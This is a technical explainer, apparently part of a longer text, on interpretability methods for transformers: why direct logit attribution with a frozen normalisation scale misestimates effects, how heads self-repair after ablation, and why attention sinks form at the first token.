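DLA(c) = [(c − m(c)) / s(r) ⊙ γ] W_U

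*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) defines the two quantities this way. Some papers call the second one the direct effect.

Suppose the residual vector is (1, −1, 1, −1) and a component adds a second copy of it. The sum, (2, −2, 2, −2), has a standard deviation of 2, so normalising it gives (1, −1, 1, −1). If we keep the scale fixed at 2, the component's share is (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5), half of the output. But if we remove the component, the standard deviation falls to 1 and the output is still (1, −1, 1, −1), so the component's direct effect on every logit is zero.

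The general error has a short formula. Take one logit L, leaving out the constant that comes from the bias, and let k = s(r) / s(r − c). Under the old divisor, the other components supply L − DLA. The new divisor multiplies this by k, so the direct effect is L − k(L − DLA), and

DLA − DE = (k − 1)(L − DLA)

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) derives an equivalent formula for replacing a head's output. The error is the relative change in the scale times the other components' total contribution to the logit, so it can be large even for a head that barely affects the scale. If the other components contribute 15 logits and the scale changes by 2% (k = 1.02), the error is 0.3, and a head with an attribution of 0.5 has a direct effect of only 0.2.

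The error also depends on which output one asks about. In the two-head example, attention added (0.08, −0.08, 0.1, −0.1) to (1, −1, 1, −1). Treating single numbers of the normalised vector as logits gives:

| Component | Output | Frozen scale | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the residual vector | First number | 0.5 | 0 |
| Attention in the two-head example | First number | 0.073 | −0.009 |
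| Attention in the two-head example | Third number minus first | 0.018 | 0.018 |

In the second row, freezing the scale gives the wrong sign. Attention adds to the first number, but it lengthens the whole vector proportionally more, so the first number ends up smaller after normalisation. The third row has no error because C's own vector contributes zero to the difference, and changing the divisor leaves that at zero.

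Removing a component usually makes the residual vector shorter, so k is above 1 unless the component was cancelling part of the rest. If the other components also favour the chosen token, the frozen scale then overstates the component's effect. Rushing and Nanda examined a last-layer head in Pythia-160M, which they picked because it shows the effect well. Setting the head's output to zero lowered the scale on all of the 2 per cent of tokens where its attribution was highest. For another last-layer head, removing a positive contribution sometimes raised the correct token's logit, as in the second row of the table. Later layers could not have caused this, because only the final normalisation responds to a last-layer head in this model.

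### Removing normalisation from GPT-2

Baroni and colleagues removed normalisation from all four sizes of GPT-2 to find out what it does in a trained model. They replaced the standard deviation in each normalisation with a constant, its average over many tokens, so that the operation became linear.

Doing this everywhere at once breaks the model. When Heimersheim tried it on GPT-2 Small, the loss stayed far above 20 or became undefined. Baroni and colleagues therefore removed one normalisation at a time while fine-tuning on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages similar to GPT-2's training data. They started with the inputs to the feed-forward layers, from the first layer to the last, then did the same for queries and keys, then for values, and finished with the normalisation before the logits. In GPT-2 Small, they removed one every two or three steps, and the process took 300 steps, or about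 160 million tokens. GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, took 800 steps, or about 410 million tokens.

They also penalised differences between the standard deviations at different positions, because a constant can replace the divisor only if the divisor doesn't vary much. An early version without the penalty worked for GPT-2 Small but not for the larger models.

As a control, they fine-tuned copies of each model for equally long with normalisation intact. The table shows the loss on held-out text from OpenWebText and on a filtered version of the Pile, a more varied collection:

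| Model | OpenWebText, control | OpenWebText, no normalisation | Pile, control | Pile, no normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

The increase in loss is between 0.01 and 0.07, and longer fine-tuning did not reduce it. This is small but not negligible, because Heimersheim estimated that an increase of 0.05 in GPT-2 Small is equivalent to shrinking the model from 117 to 93 million parameters.

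The filter on the Pile strongly affects the result for GPT-2 XL. On unfiltered text, its average loss without normalisation was 130, although the median was 1.09, close to the original model's 1.01. Three of the 10,000 samples caused the high average. They contained characters such as tabs and form feeds in combinations missing from the fine-tuning data, and the loss on single tokens reached 5 million. Normalisation apparently protects a model from extreme outputs on unfamiliar input, which an average over ordinary text doesn't show.

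Later work reached similar results with other methods. In *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026) gradually removed all the chosen normalisations together instead of one by one. Their GPT-2 XL without any normalisation had a loss of 2.531 on OpenWebText and 2.65 on the unfiltered Pile, so the extreme failures are avoidable. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reports that loss rose by only 0.009 when all 25 normalisations were replaced in a model of GPT-2's scale that uses sparsemax as its attention function.

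### The size of the error in GPT-2 Small

Baroni and colleagues computed both the direct effect and direct logit attribution for every head of GPT-2 Small, on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens and for the logit of the correct next token. They divided the average absolute error by the average absolute direct effect:

| Version of GPT-2 Small | Error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 49% | 30–66% |
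| Fine-tuned, with normalisation | 58% | 39–75% |
| Fine-tuned, without normalisation | 0% | 0–0% |

The zero follows from the algebra, since the two formulas are identical when the divisor is constant. The 49 per cent is the important result. The fine-tuned control shows that fine-tuning alone did not remove the error.

The 49 per cent figure is one average divided by another, so heads and tokens with large errors dominate it, and the error in any one attribution may be different. The figure also applies to the logit of a single token. For a difference between two logits, the other components' contributions may largely cancel, as in the third row of the toy table, and the error would then be smaller. Rushing and Nanda first subtract the average logit over the vocabulary, which removes the part that all tokens share.

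### Confidence neurons

A frozen scale also hides a mechanism the model uses to lower its confidence. The last feed-forward layer of GPT-2 contains a few neurons with large output weights that change all the logits by about the same amount. A uniform change doesn't affect the probabilities, so these neurons appear useless under direct logit attribution. But they also make the final vector longer, so normalisation divides by a larger number and the logits move closer together. For example, logits of 2 and 0 give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. If the divisor doubles, the logits become 1 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.73 and 0.27. These neurons are called confidence neurons or entropy neurons because they make the model less confident without changing which token is most likely.

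Baroni and colleagues found the same three leading confidence neurons in the original GPT-2 Medium, the fine-tuned control and the version without normalisation. Replacing each neuron's activation with its average over 1,000 sequences raised the original model's loss for all three neurons. It had a much weaker effect in the control and no effect in the model without normalisation, which lacks the mechanism these neurons work through.

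The model without normalisation was also overconfident. The average entropy of its predictions, which is higher when a model is less certain, was 2.53, compared with 2.86 for the original. Baroni and colleagues suspect that the loss of the confidence neurons is only part of the reason. Kanavalau and colleagues describe another possible cause. Making the last vector slightly longer doesn't change the loss if a final normalisation follows, but without one it makes the logits larger, and training pushes the logits up whenever the correct token is already ahead. In their small models, the logits grew rapidly when they removed the final normalisation without adding anything else to control the scale.

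Heimersheim argued that the usual practice of freezing the scale probably doesn't hide important behaviour, because a model can adapt to losing normalisation. The confidence neurons are an exception. The small increase in loss shows that a model can work without the rescaling, but the original model does use it.

### Does this apply to the original model?

Attributions in the model without normalisation are exact only for that model. Fine-tuning may have changed what individual heads do, so these attributions can't be used to correct those for the same heads in the original model. In the fine-tuned model, the confidence neurons are inactive and the first token no longer has an unusually long vector. Baroni and colleagues recommend caution in using these models as stand-ins for the originals.

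They tested only GPT-2. Training sometimes failed, most often while they were removing the normalisation of the values, and the larger models needed a lot of tuning. Kanavalau and colleagues extended the approach to models with RMSNorm trained from scratch. Gradually removing the normalisations inside the blocks raised the loss by 0.7 to 1.5 per cent, but the largest of these models had 30 million parameters. The 49 per cent figure is also for GPT-2 Small, and the error could be larger or smaller in bigger models. They have more heads, each of which might change the scale less, but their residual vectors and logits differ too.

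### Attribution patching did not improve

Activation patching, unlike direct logit attribution, includes what later layers do with a head's output. One runs the model on two related prompts, copies an internal vector from one run into the other, and records how an output score f changes. This takes a separate run for every vector. Attribution patching estimates all the changes from a single gradient:

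f(a + δ) − f(a) ≈ ∇f(a) · δ

where a is the vector in the run that one changes and δ is the difference between the two runs.

Researchers had expected layer normalisation to be a major source of error in attribution patching. A small change in the residual vector's length has no effect after normalisation, so the gradient in that direction is zero, but a patch may be far too large for a gradient to describe. Baroni and colleagues tested this on 480 prompts of the Mary and John type, patching the residual stream before each block of GPT-2 Small, where attribution patching was known to do badly. Removing normalisation didn't reduce the error. The average improvement over the fine-tuned control was −0.026, a slight worsening, with a standard deviation of 0.082 between layers.

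They conclude that the errors probably come from the model's other nonlinear parts. It may also matter that attribution patching never froze the scale. Its gradient includes the divisor's first-order response, which is enough to correctly estimate that the copied residual vector has zero effect. The gradient estimates attention's effect on the first number in the toy table as −0.008, close to the true −0.009, whereas freezing the scale gave 0.073.

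### Second-order corrections

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, looked for the source of the remaining error. They write it as

error = ½ δᵀ H δ + remainder

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of f, which describes how the gradient itself changes as the vector moves. One might hope to estimate this from the curvature of the patched neuron's own activation function. But that curvature was almost uncorrelated with the curvature of the whole network after the neuron (r = 0.04), and correcting with it produced errors above 750 per cent. The error depends mainly on how later layers respond.

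We can calculate δᵀ H δ with one more backward pass, without writing out H. Adding half of it to the estimate corrects the leading error, but this can overshoot if the patch is large. For example, suppose f(x) = 1 − e⁻ˣ and the patch moves x from 0 to 3. The true effect is 0.95, the gradient estimate is 3, and the corrected estimate is −1.5. If we divide the patch into five equal steps and calculate a new gradient and correction at each, the total is 0.88.

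Zhang and Wang compared the estimates with exact activation patching for the five components with the largest effects. The table shows the average error as a percentage of the range of true effects:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
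| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

The correction works well for names in GPT-2 and Llama. In Pythia-410M, one correction step overshoots, and five steps do slightly better than no correction. On factual prompts, where the patch comes from replacing a word with a random one, most of the error remains even after five steps.

Zhang and Wang also divide the size of the second-order term by the size of the original estimate, and treat a high ratio as a warning that the estimate may be wrong. In GPT-2, a head that detects repeated names ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by attribution patching. Its ratio was 1.32, and the second-order correction moved it up to 12th. On Pythia-410M, flagging ratios above 0.3 caught 89 per cent of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36 per cent of the flagged estimates were that far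 off.

Another remedy is to measure a few effects exactly and use the errors to correct other estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that many errors on the same prompt have the same sign. They measured a small sample of components, added the median error to all the other estimates, and used their remaining measurements to check the largest ones. For neurons in Gemma-2-9B, this left 17 to 26 per cent less error than using every measurement on the largest estimates. The errors of individual heads also recur from prompt to prompt. Corrections learned on earlier prompts reduced the error in heads' average effects on factual completion by 75 to 79 per cent. This approach is therefore more promising than adding second-order terms for this kind of task, where those terms help least.

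### Attribution in larger models

Frozen scales remain common in larger models because they make attribution fast. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) starts from the direction of the chosen logit and passes it backwards through a network with frozen normalisation and linearised attention and feed-forward layers. This scores all components at once and includes their effects through later layers. On the name task in Llama-3.1-8B, the scores for all 1,024 heads had a correlation of 0.80 with those from exact activation patching, and the two methods shared 14 of their top 20 heads. The rank correlation was only 0.39, which the paper attributes to the roughly 900 heads with almost no effect, whose order is mostly noise. On long question-answering prompts, the method took 129 seconds, compared with 5,371 for activation patching.

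This is good evidence that a frozen scale can be accurate enough to find the most important heads. It doesn't isolate the error due to normalisation, and Jantsch and colleagues expect their method to do worse where components interact strongly.

Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, use an even simpler score to find heads that retrieve an answer from a long text when the answer isn't a word that could be copied. They take the dot product of each head's output with the direction of the correct token, leaving out the final normalisation, and compare the contributions from the relevant passage with those from the rest of the text. When they disabled the top 50 heads in Qwen3-8B by replacing their queries with averages, the score for correct answers fell from 0.401 to zero. It fell only to 0.292 when they disabled the 50 heads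 chosen by the best earlier method, which relies on attention weights.

The score was less successful at identifying heads that matter individually. Only two of its top ten heads in Qwen3-8B, and three in Gemma-3-12B, were also in the top ten by activation patching. Much of this disagreement may be unrelated to normalisation. A head can write something that raises the answer's logit only after a later feed-forward layer transforms it, and changing the divisor would not reveal this effect. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) describes an extreme case in a Gemma model, where late heads had a direct logit attribution of zero but removing them still changed the output.

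### When is a frozen scale defensible?

A frozen scale divides the output of a single run exactly, and it is also reasonable for comparing heads at one position. Gema and colleagues point out that the final rescaling is about the same for all heads at one generation step, so leaving it out doesn't change their ranking.

However, that order ranks the heads by their contributions, which may differ from ranking them by the effect of removing them. The component that copies the residual vector would outrank every head with a smaller share, although removing it has no effect. The two rankings should agree if each head changes the scale very little, or if the output is the difference between two logits and the other components contribute about equally to both.

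Comparisons between positions or prompts are less reliable. A head that writes the same vector at two positions gets half the attribution at the one where the final residual vector is twice as long. This correctly reflects its smaller contribution to the logit, but not a difference in what the head did. However, leaving out the normalisation divisor gives positions with long residual vectors too much weight in an average over positions.

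Freezing the scale is a poor choice for studying components that work by changing it, such as confidence neurons. It is also a poor choice for removing many heads at once, which can change the scale far more than removing any one of them. For direct effects, there is little reason to accept the error, because the exact calculation needs only one new standard deviation for each component and position, and no further run of the model.

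## Why does removing a head often change so little?

Ablation avoids the errors of a frozen scale because it reruns the model without the head. But the measured effect is often tiny, even for heads with a large attribution.

### The pruning experiments of 2019

In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) set the output of one head at a time to zero in two trained models and tested them without retraining. One was the large version of the original transformer, which translated English into French with 16 heads in each attention layer. The other was standard BERT, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In the translation model's encoder, the part that reads the English sentence, only 8 of 96 heads made a statistically significant difference when removed, and removing four of those improved the translations. The full model scored 36.05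 BLEU, and removing any one head lowered the score by at most 0.53.

Next they removed all but the best head in a single layer. BERT's accuracy never fell by more than 1 point, whichever layer they chose. The translation model's score fell by less than 1.6 BLEU for 17 of its 18 attention layers, but by 13.56 for the last of the layers connecting the French output to the English input.

They then removed heads across the whole model, starting with those that a gradient-based score ranked least important. The translation model could lose 20 per cent of its heads and BERT 40 per cent without noticeable harm, but performance dropped sharply beyond those points.

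The BLEU score fell to around 30 when only 20 per cent of the 96 encoder heads were left. The effects of removing each head alone don't predict this drop. They add up to a gain of about 2.6 BLEU, which would imply that the encoder works better with no attention at all.

In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) removed far more heads with much less loss of translation quality. They multiplied the output of each encoder head by a learned gate and continued training with a penalty on the number of open gates. An English–Russian model lost only 0.15 BLEU when 10 of its 48 encoder heads remained. On film subtitles, a model with 4 heads stayed within 0.25 BLEU of the full model. The last heads to be removed tended to have a recognisable function, such as attending to the neighbouring word or linking a verb to its object.

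Ten of 48 heads is 21 per cent, about the share at which the other model had lost 6 BLEU. The models and languages differ, but retraining is probably the main reason for the gap. The encoder kept learning while its heads were removed, so the remaining parts could learn to do what the removed heads had done. Voita and colleagues therefore show how few heads a translation encoder needs, which may be fewer than the original encoder used.

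### Four explanations

A head may be unimportant, at least on the text used for the test. Many heads contribute substantially to the prediction on only a small share of tokens, so averaging over a whole test set can make them look useless.

A head's output may also be small compared with the residual vector. In the two-head example, removing both heads changes the normalised vector at position C by less than 1 per cent of its length. The mixing ratio is low in such cases, but even a short vector can matter if a later layer reads exactly that direction.

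Other heads may also duplicate the work of the removed one. Suppose the correct token leads its only competitor by 6 logits, and two heads supply 3 each. Its probability is 0.998 with both heads, 0.953 with one and 0.5 with neither. Accuracy doesn't change when either head is removed alone, but it falls to chance when both are. The loss of a single head would show in the logit difference, but can easily leave accuracy and BLEU unchanged.

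Finally, later components may compensate by changing their own output. In that case even the logit falls by less than the head had contributed.

The first two explanations suggest that many such heads can be removed together, but the last two suggest that this is risky. Interactions between heads can also make a head look too important when it is removed alone. In the two-head example, removing either head alone changes the normalised vector about ten times as much as removing both, because each head cancels what the other takes from token B. Kadem and Zheng (2026) point out in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that common tests of faithfulness rely on the assumption that removing one component has the same effect whatever else is present. If the effect depends on which other components are present, a head has no single importance for an ablation to measure.

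### The Hydra effect

The first evidence for compensation came from sentences of the Mary and John type. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues identified three heads in GPT-2 Small, the name movers, that copy the correct name to the output. When they removed these heads, other heads began copying the name instead. The researchers suspected the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network.

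McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. The model had trained without dropout, so dropout can't be a necessary cause. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of a whole attention layer with its output on other prompts (resample ablation). For each layer, they compared the resulting change in the top token's logit with the layer's direct logit attribution.

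For most layers and prompts, ablation did less damage than the attribution indicates, even though it also deprives later layers of information. In one example, ablating the attention in layer 18 made the attention in layer 20 contribute more to the answer, while other attention layers hardly changed. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the logit of the most likely token, lowered it less after the ablation.

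After ablations in the middle layers, attention and feed-forward layers together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. Attention supplied more of the compensation after early ablations, and feed-forward layers supplied more after late ones. When layer 23 of 32 was ablated, almost all the compensation came from feed-forward layers, and a straight-line fit to the ablated layer's own attribution explained 92 per cent of the variance in compensation.

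### How the parts of a repair add up

Rushing and Nanda extended this to single heads and ordinary text. They define self-repair as the part of the expected loss that doesn't occur:

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's attribution

If a head with an attribution of 0.5 stops contributing and the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Removing a head often changes little partly because the final normalisation scales up what remains when the residual vector gets shorter. For example, zeroing one last-layer head in Pythia-160M shortened the vector by around 5 per cent. Later heads and feed-forward layers account for the rest of the compensation.

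To see how they combine, suppose the correct token has a logit of 10. The head we remove supplies 1 of this, a later group of neurons that counteracts the head supplies −0.4, a backup head supplies 0.1, and everything else supplies 9.3. After the removal, the neurons have nothing to counteract and fall silent, the backup rises to 0.3, and normalisation enlarges what remains by 3 per cent:

| What responds to the removal | Logit | Loss |
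|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.00 | 1.00 |
| Normalisation | 9.27 | 0.73 |
| Normalisation and the neurons | 9.68 | 0.32 |
| Normalisation, the neurons and the backup | 9.89 | 0.11 |

Ablating a head that contributed 1 causes a loss of only 0.11. The neurons make up the largest share of the difference. They never promote the correct token, but they stop suppressing it, which Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure.

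Rushing and Nanda estimated how much of the repair in real models was due to normalisation, using the 2 per cent of tokens where each head's attribution was highest. They divided this amount by the head's attribution, limited each ratio to between 0 and 100 per cent, and found an average of around 30 per cent in many layers. This is a share of the head's attribution, although the paper sometimes describes it as a share of the total repair. Without the limits, a few extreme ratios dominated the average, so they treat the figure as a sign that the mechanism matters, not as a precise measurement.

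Anti-erasure is concentrated in a few neurons at a time. When one late head in Llama-7B was ablated, the most responsive of the 11,008 neurons in the last feed-forward layer made up for at least 10 per cent of the head's attribution in over 40 per cent of cases. But the neurons differ from prompt to prompt. When one head in Pythia-160M was ablated, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16 per cent of the tokens examined. Many other neurons changed slightly, some in each direction, and their effects largely cancelled out.

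Repair also varies greatly between tokens for the same head. It can be negligible, or it can exceed the head's contribution, in which case removing the head improves the prediction. So even when repair averages 70 per cent, one can't recover the head's contribution to each prediction by multiplying the ablation effect by a fixed factor.

It is unclear why a model would learn to repair damage that never occurs in normal use. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training occasionally breaks components, which would reward robustness. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many layers each refine a running prediction of the next token. A head that copies a name might then also write a signal that the name has been copied, and a later head would copy it if that signal were missing. They support this with a head in GPT-2 Medium that contributes less when they add its own output to its input. But heads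 that attend to the previous token or continue a repeated sequence don't seem to have such backups. The part of the repair due to normalisation needs no such explanation, because it follows from the arithmetic.

### Finding the backup heads

Rescaling could in principle produce the appearance of backup heads, since it enlarges the contribution of every remaining head. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, tested this on the name movers in GPT-2 Small. They measured how much each group of heads contributes to the lead of the correct name over the other name, in logits:

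| | Before removal | After removing the name movers |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight known backup heads | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Actual lead, including all other components | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The lead falls by only 0.28, although the heads responsible for most of it have been removed. The backups gain 1.11 and the other heads 1.16, so the known backups account for only about half of the compensation among heads. The other heads' total changes from negative to positive, which rescaling can't explain because it only multiplies the total by a positive number. Some of these heads probably suppressed the correct name less once the name movers no longer promoted it.

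A backup is hard to find in the intact model. Gong and colleagues illustrate this with an output of the form

q + (1 − q) b

where q is 1 if the primary heads are present and 0 if they aren't, and b is the activity of the backup. When q is 1, the output is 1 whatever b is, so both the gradient and the effect of removing the backup are zero. A head that never does anything gives the same results. When q is 0, the whole output comes from b.

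Their method therefore measures the effect of removing a head twice, with the name movers present and with them removed, and ranks heads by the growth between the two:

growth(u) = E(z_S − z_S,u) − E(z − z_u)

Here z is the vector of logits, the subscripts list what has gone (the name movers S, the head u, or both), and E measures the size of a change, with more weight on tokens that the intact model considers likely. The detection score below is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so 0.5 is chance:

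| Ranking | Detection score |
|---|---|
| Effect of removing the head, name movers present | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based estimate, name movers present | 0.665 |
| Effect of removing the head, name movers absent | 0.758 |
| Growth between the two conditions | 0.941 |
| Growth, with the normalisation scale frozen | 0.983 |

Freezing the layer-norm scale at its original values improves detection of the backup heads, so rescaling does not create the backup signal. With the scale frozen, the backups kept 81 per cent of their growth, while the average growth of the other heads fell from about zero to below zero. Rescaling had therefore added a little to the backups' growth and rather more noise to the rest of the ranking.

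The backups also respond specifically to the loss of the name movers. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for sets similar to the name movers in depth, in the damage done by removing them, and in how much their removal changed the output. When they removed these sets instead, the average detection score was only 0.40.

To check that the backups cause the repair, they removed the name movers and held the eight backups at their original outputs. The lead fell by a further 0.57, only half of what the backups had gained, presumably because other components compensated for them in turn.

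This is strong evidence for one well-studied task. For other mechanisms, growth agreed with separately measured repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. Even in GPT-2, the eight top-ranked heads included only four of the eight known backup heads.

### Layers that undo the previous layer

Layers also counteract each other in ordinary runs, when there is no damage to repair. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measures the cosine similarity between the total contributions that different blocks make to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma, the contributions of neighbouring blocks point in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine of about −0.2. Those of blocks further apart mostly do not. The pattern is strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers.

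The correction emerges during training. In OLMo 7B, it was absent after 5 per cent of training, had begun to appear by 21 per cent, and strengthened afterwards. The feed-forward layers do most of the correction, since their outputs oppose both the preceding feed-forward layer and the attention output just before them.

Patrawala and colleagues tested whether a layer responds directly to the previous layer by rescaling the previous layer's contribution to its input. Doubling that contribution made the next layer oppose it more, and the response was roughly linear. When they removed it, the cosine between the removed contribution and the next layer's output became positive in some layers, so the next layer partly supplied what was missing.

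One possible cause is that normalisation hides the length of the residual vector from each sublayer. A sublayer can't adjust its output to that length, so it might add too much, and the next layer would then have to take some of it back. But this would explain a uniform reduction, and the actual correction is selective. If a layer responds to a small addition Δ with λΔ, what remains is

Δ + λΔ = (1 + λ)Δ

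λ clustered around −1 and 0.5 in the directions that made up most of the preceding layer's contribution. A value of −1 cancels that contribution completely, and 0.5 increases it by half.

The correction is also strong in two models that place their normalisation differently. Gemma 2 normalises the output of each sublayer as well as its input, which should make the length of the residual vector more predictable. OLMo 2 normalises only the output, so the length does reach its feed-forward layers. Patrawala and colleagues suggest instead that one layer produces several possible features and the next removes those that don't fit the context, but they haven't tested this directly.

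Ablating an output that the next layer would have cancelled changes little, however large the output was. The effect resembles anti-erasure. But this can't be the general explanation for self-repair, because GPT-2 doesn't show this cancellation between neighbouring layers, although it has backup heads.

### Interpreting a small ablation effect

If removing a head without retraining has little effect, the model can do without that head on the data and measure tested, provided the rest of the model is in place and can respond to the change. This justifies removing that one head to save computation. It doesn't show that the head contributed little in the intact model, that it can be safely removed along with other heads, or that it is unimportant on other text.

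Ablation is still useful for finding important heads despite self-repair. Rushing and Nanda argue that a few heads usually matter far more than the rest, so they still stand out after a partial repair. Ablation is less reliable for borderline heads and for narrow tasks where the repair is nearly complete.

Several controls help to distinguish the possible explanations:

- Measure the change in the correct token's logit or log-probability as well as accuracy, and look at the tokens where the head's attribution is high as well as at the average.
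- Compare zero ablation with mean or resample ablation. Zeroing tends to change the length of the residual vector most. For the Pythia-160M head whose zeroing always lowered the final scale on high-attribution tokens, resample ablation did so on 91 per cent of them.
- Repeat the ablation with the normalisation scale frozen. If the effect grows, rescaling had hidden part of it.
- Hold later heads and feed-forward layers at their original outputs. If the effect grows, they had compensated, and releasing them one group at a time shows which ones.
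- Remove suspected duplicates or backups together with the head, and compare the result with the sum of the separate effects and with random sets of heads that do similar damage. In GPT-2, removing the name movers and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects would suggest.

Holding components at their original outputs also creates combinations of outputs that never occur in a normal run, so these controls can't give a definitive measure of a head's importance. But they do separate the head's own contribution from the changes that removing it causes in the rest of the model.

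## Why do heads put so much attention on the first token?

The average head in GPT-2 gives 40 per cent of its attention to the first token and only 0.3 per cent to each of the next three, according to Basavaraj and Kumar. Researchers use the term "attention sink" for a position that receives this much attention but contributes little content. Sinks dominate the attention maps of most language models, and they result from the three components introduced earlier.

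### A place for unused weight

The weights of a position must sum to 1, so a head can't attend to nothing. But it can put its weight on a token whose transformed value is close to zero. Take head 1 of the running example, with weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 on A, B and C, and place a token S in front with f(S) = 0. If S gets a weight of 0.9, the other three share the remaining 0.1 in the same proportions as before. The head output shrinks from (0.18, −0.18, 0, 0) to (0.018, −0.018, 0, 0). In general,

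headᵢ = αᵢₛ f(S) + (1 − αᵢₛ) Σⱼ α̃ᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)

where αᵢₛ is the weight on S, the sum runs over the other tokens, and α̃ᵢⱼ are their weights rescaled to sum to 1. When f(S) is near zero, the factor 1 − αᵢₛ acts as a volume control for the head.

Reducing a head's output is harmless because the residual connection still carries the token's own vector. Without that connection, the next normalisation would scale a lone head's tiny output back up to full length, undoing the reduction.

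This use of a sink is known as a no-op, after the computer instruction that does nothing. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, prove that it requires a short transformed value. If the sink's weight is at least 1 − ε, the head output is no longer than δ, and no transformed value is longer than V, then

‖f(S)‖ ≤ (δ + εV) / (1 − ε)

With a weight of 0.9, an output of at most 0.02 and values no longer than 1, f(S) can't be longer than 0.13.

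In 2019, Jesse Vig and Yonatan Belinkov called such patterns "null attention", and Kevin Clark and colleagues found something similar in BERT's attention to [SEP]. Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues introduced the term "attention sink" in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023). They found that in texts of 4,096 tokens, more than half of the last token's attention often went to the first token in all but the two lowest layers.

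Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, count a head as having a sink if the first token gets more than 30 per cent of its attention on average. The table gives the percentage of such heads for three kinds of input:

| Model | Ordinary text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 77.0 | 70.3 | 62.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 97.5 | 75.2 | 0 |
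| Llama 2 7B | 92.5 | 90.1 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.0 | 91.2 | 0 |

Attention sinks still form at the first token when the input is random tokens, so they don't depend on the meaning of the text. Repeating one token from the start of the text removes the sinks in Mistral and Llama, because every repeat then has the same vector as the first token. GPT-2 keeps its sinks because it adds a different position vector to each token, so the first token stays distinct.

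### How a long vector becomes a fixed key

In many models, the first token's residual vector is far longer than the others, mostly because of a few very large entries, which Mingjie Sun and colleagues called massive activations in 2024. This length is not itself what attracts attention, because pre-norm models rescale each vector before the heads read it. In Llama 3 8B, Gu and colleagues found that the first token's keys and values are shorter than average. Its scores are high because its key points in nearly the same direction as the other tokens' queries.

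Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how massive activations arise at the first token in Llama and Qwen models. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear map to it in every text. This map turns the token's vector towards a direction that an early feed-forward layer (in Llama 2 7B, the one in the second block) amplifies enormously. In the seven models they tested, at least 98 per cent of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first. The residual connection then carries these activations forward until one or more late layers cancel them.

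Normalisation makes the long vector almost the same for every first token. Suppose two different first tokens have the vectors (1000, 2, −1, 3) and (1000, −3, 1, 2). RMSNorm with a gain of 1 divides both by about 500, which gives (2, 0.004, −0.002, 0.006) and (2, −0.006, 0.002, 0.004). The differences between the tokens almost disappear. A head can therefore learn one key and one short value for the first position that work on any text.

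GPT-2 reaches a similar result by another route. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, point out that GPT-2's queries include a learned bias, which adds the same amount to a token's score whichever position is attending. This amount is especially large for the first token, because the first feed-forward layer turns its position vector into massive activations that match the bias. To test this, they changed one component at a time and measured the average attention to the first token in layers 4 to 11 of the smallest GPT-2:

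| Change | Attention to the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set the first token's word vector to zero | 0.561 |
| Set the query biases to zero | 0.251 |
| Give the first token the second position's vector | 0.017 |
| Disconnect the three massive entries from the keys | 0.367 |
| Disconnect three random entries from the keys | 0.563 |

The sink in GPT-2 depends on the token's position, not on which word it is. But Ran-Milo and colleagues stress that other models form sinks without query biases or without position vectors, so no single circuit explains all sinks.

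### When sinks emerge in training

Gu and colleagues trained small Llama-style models with about 60 million parameters, not counting the word vectors. Sinks appeared after 1,000 to 2,000 of 20,000 training steps, but not when the training data was too limited. Their position also depended on the data. When the first two tokens of every training text were random, the sink moved to the second token.

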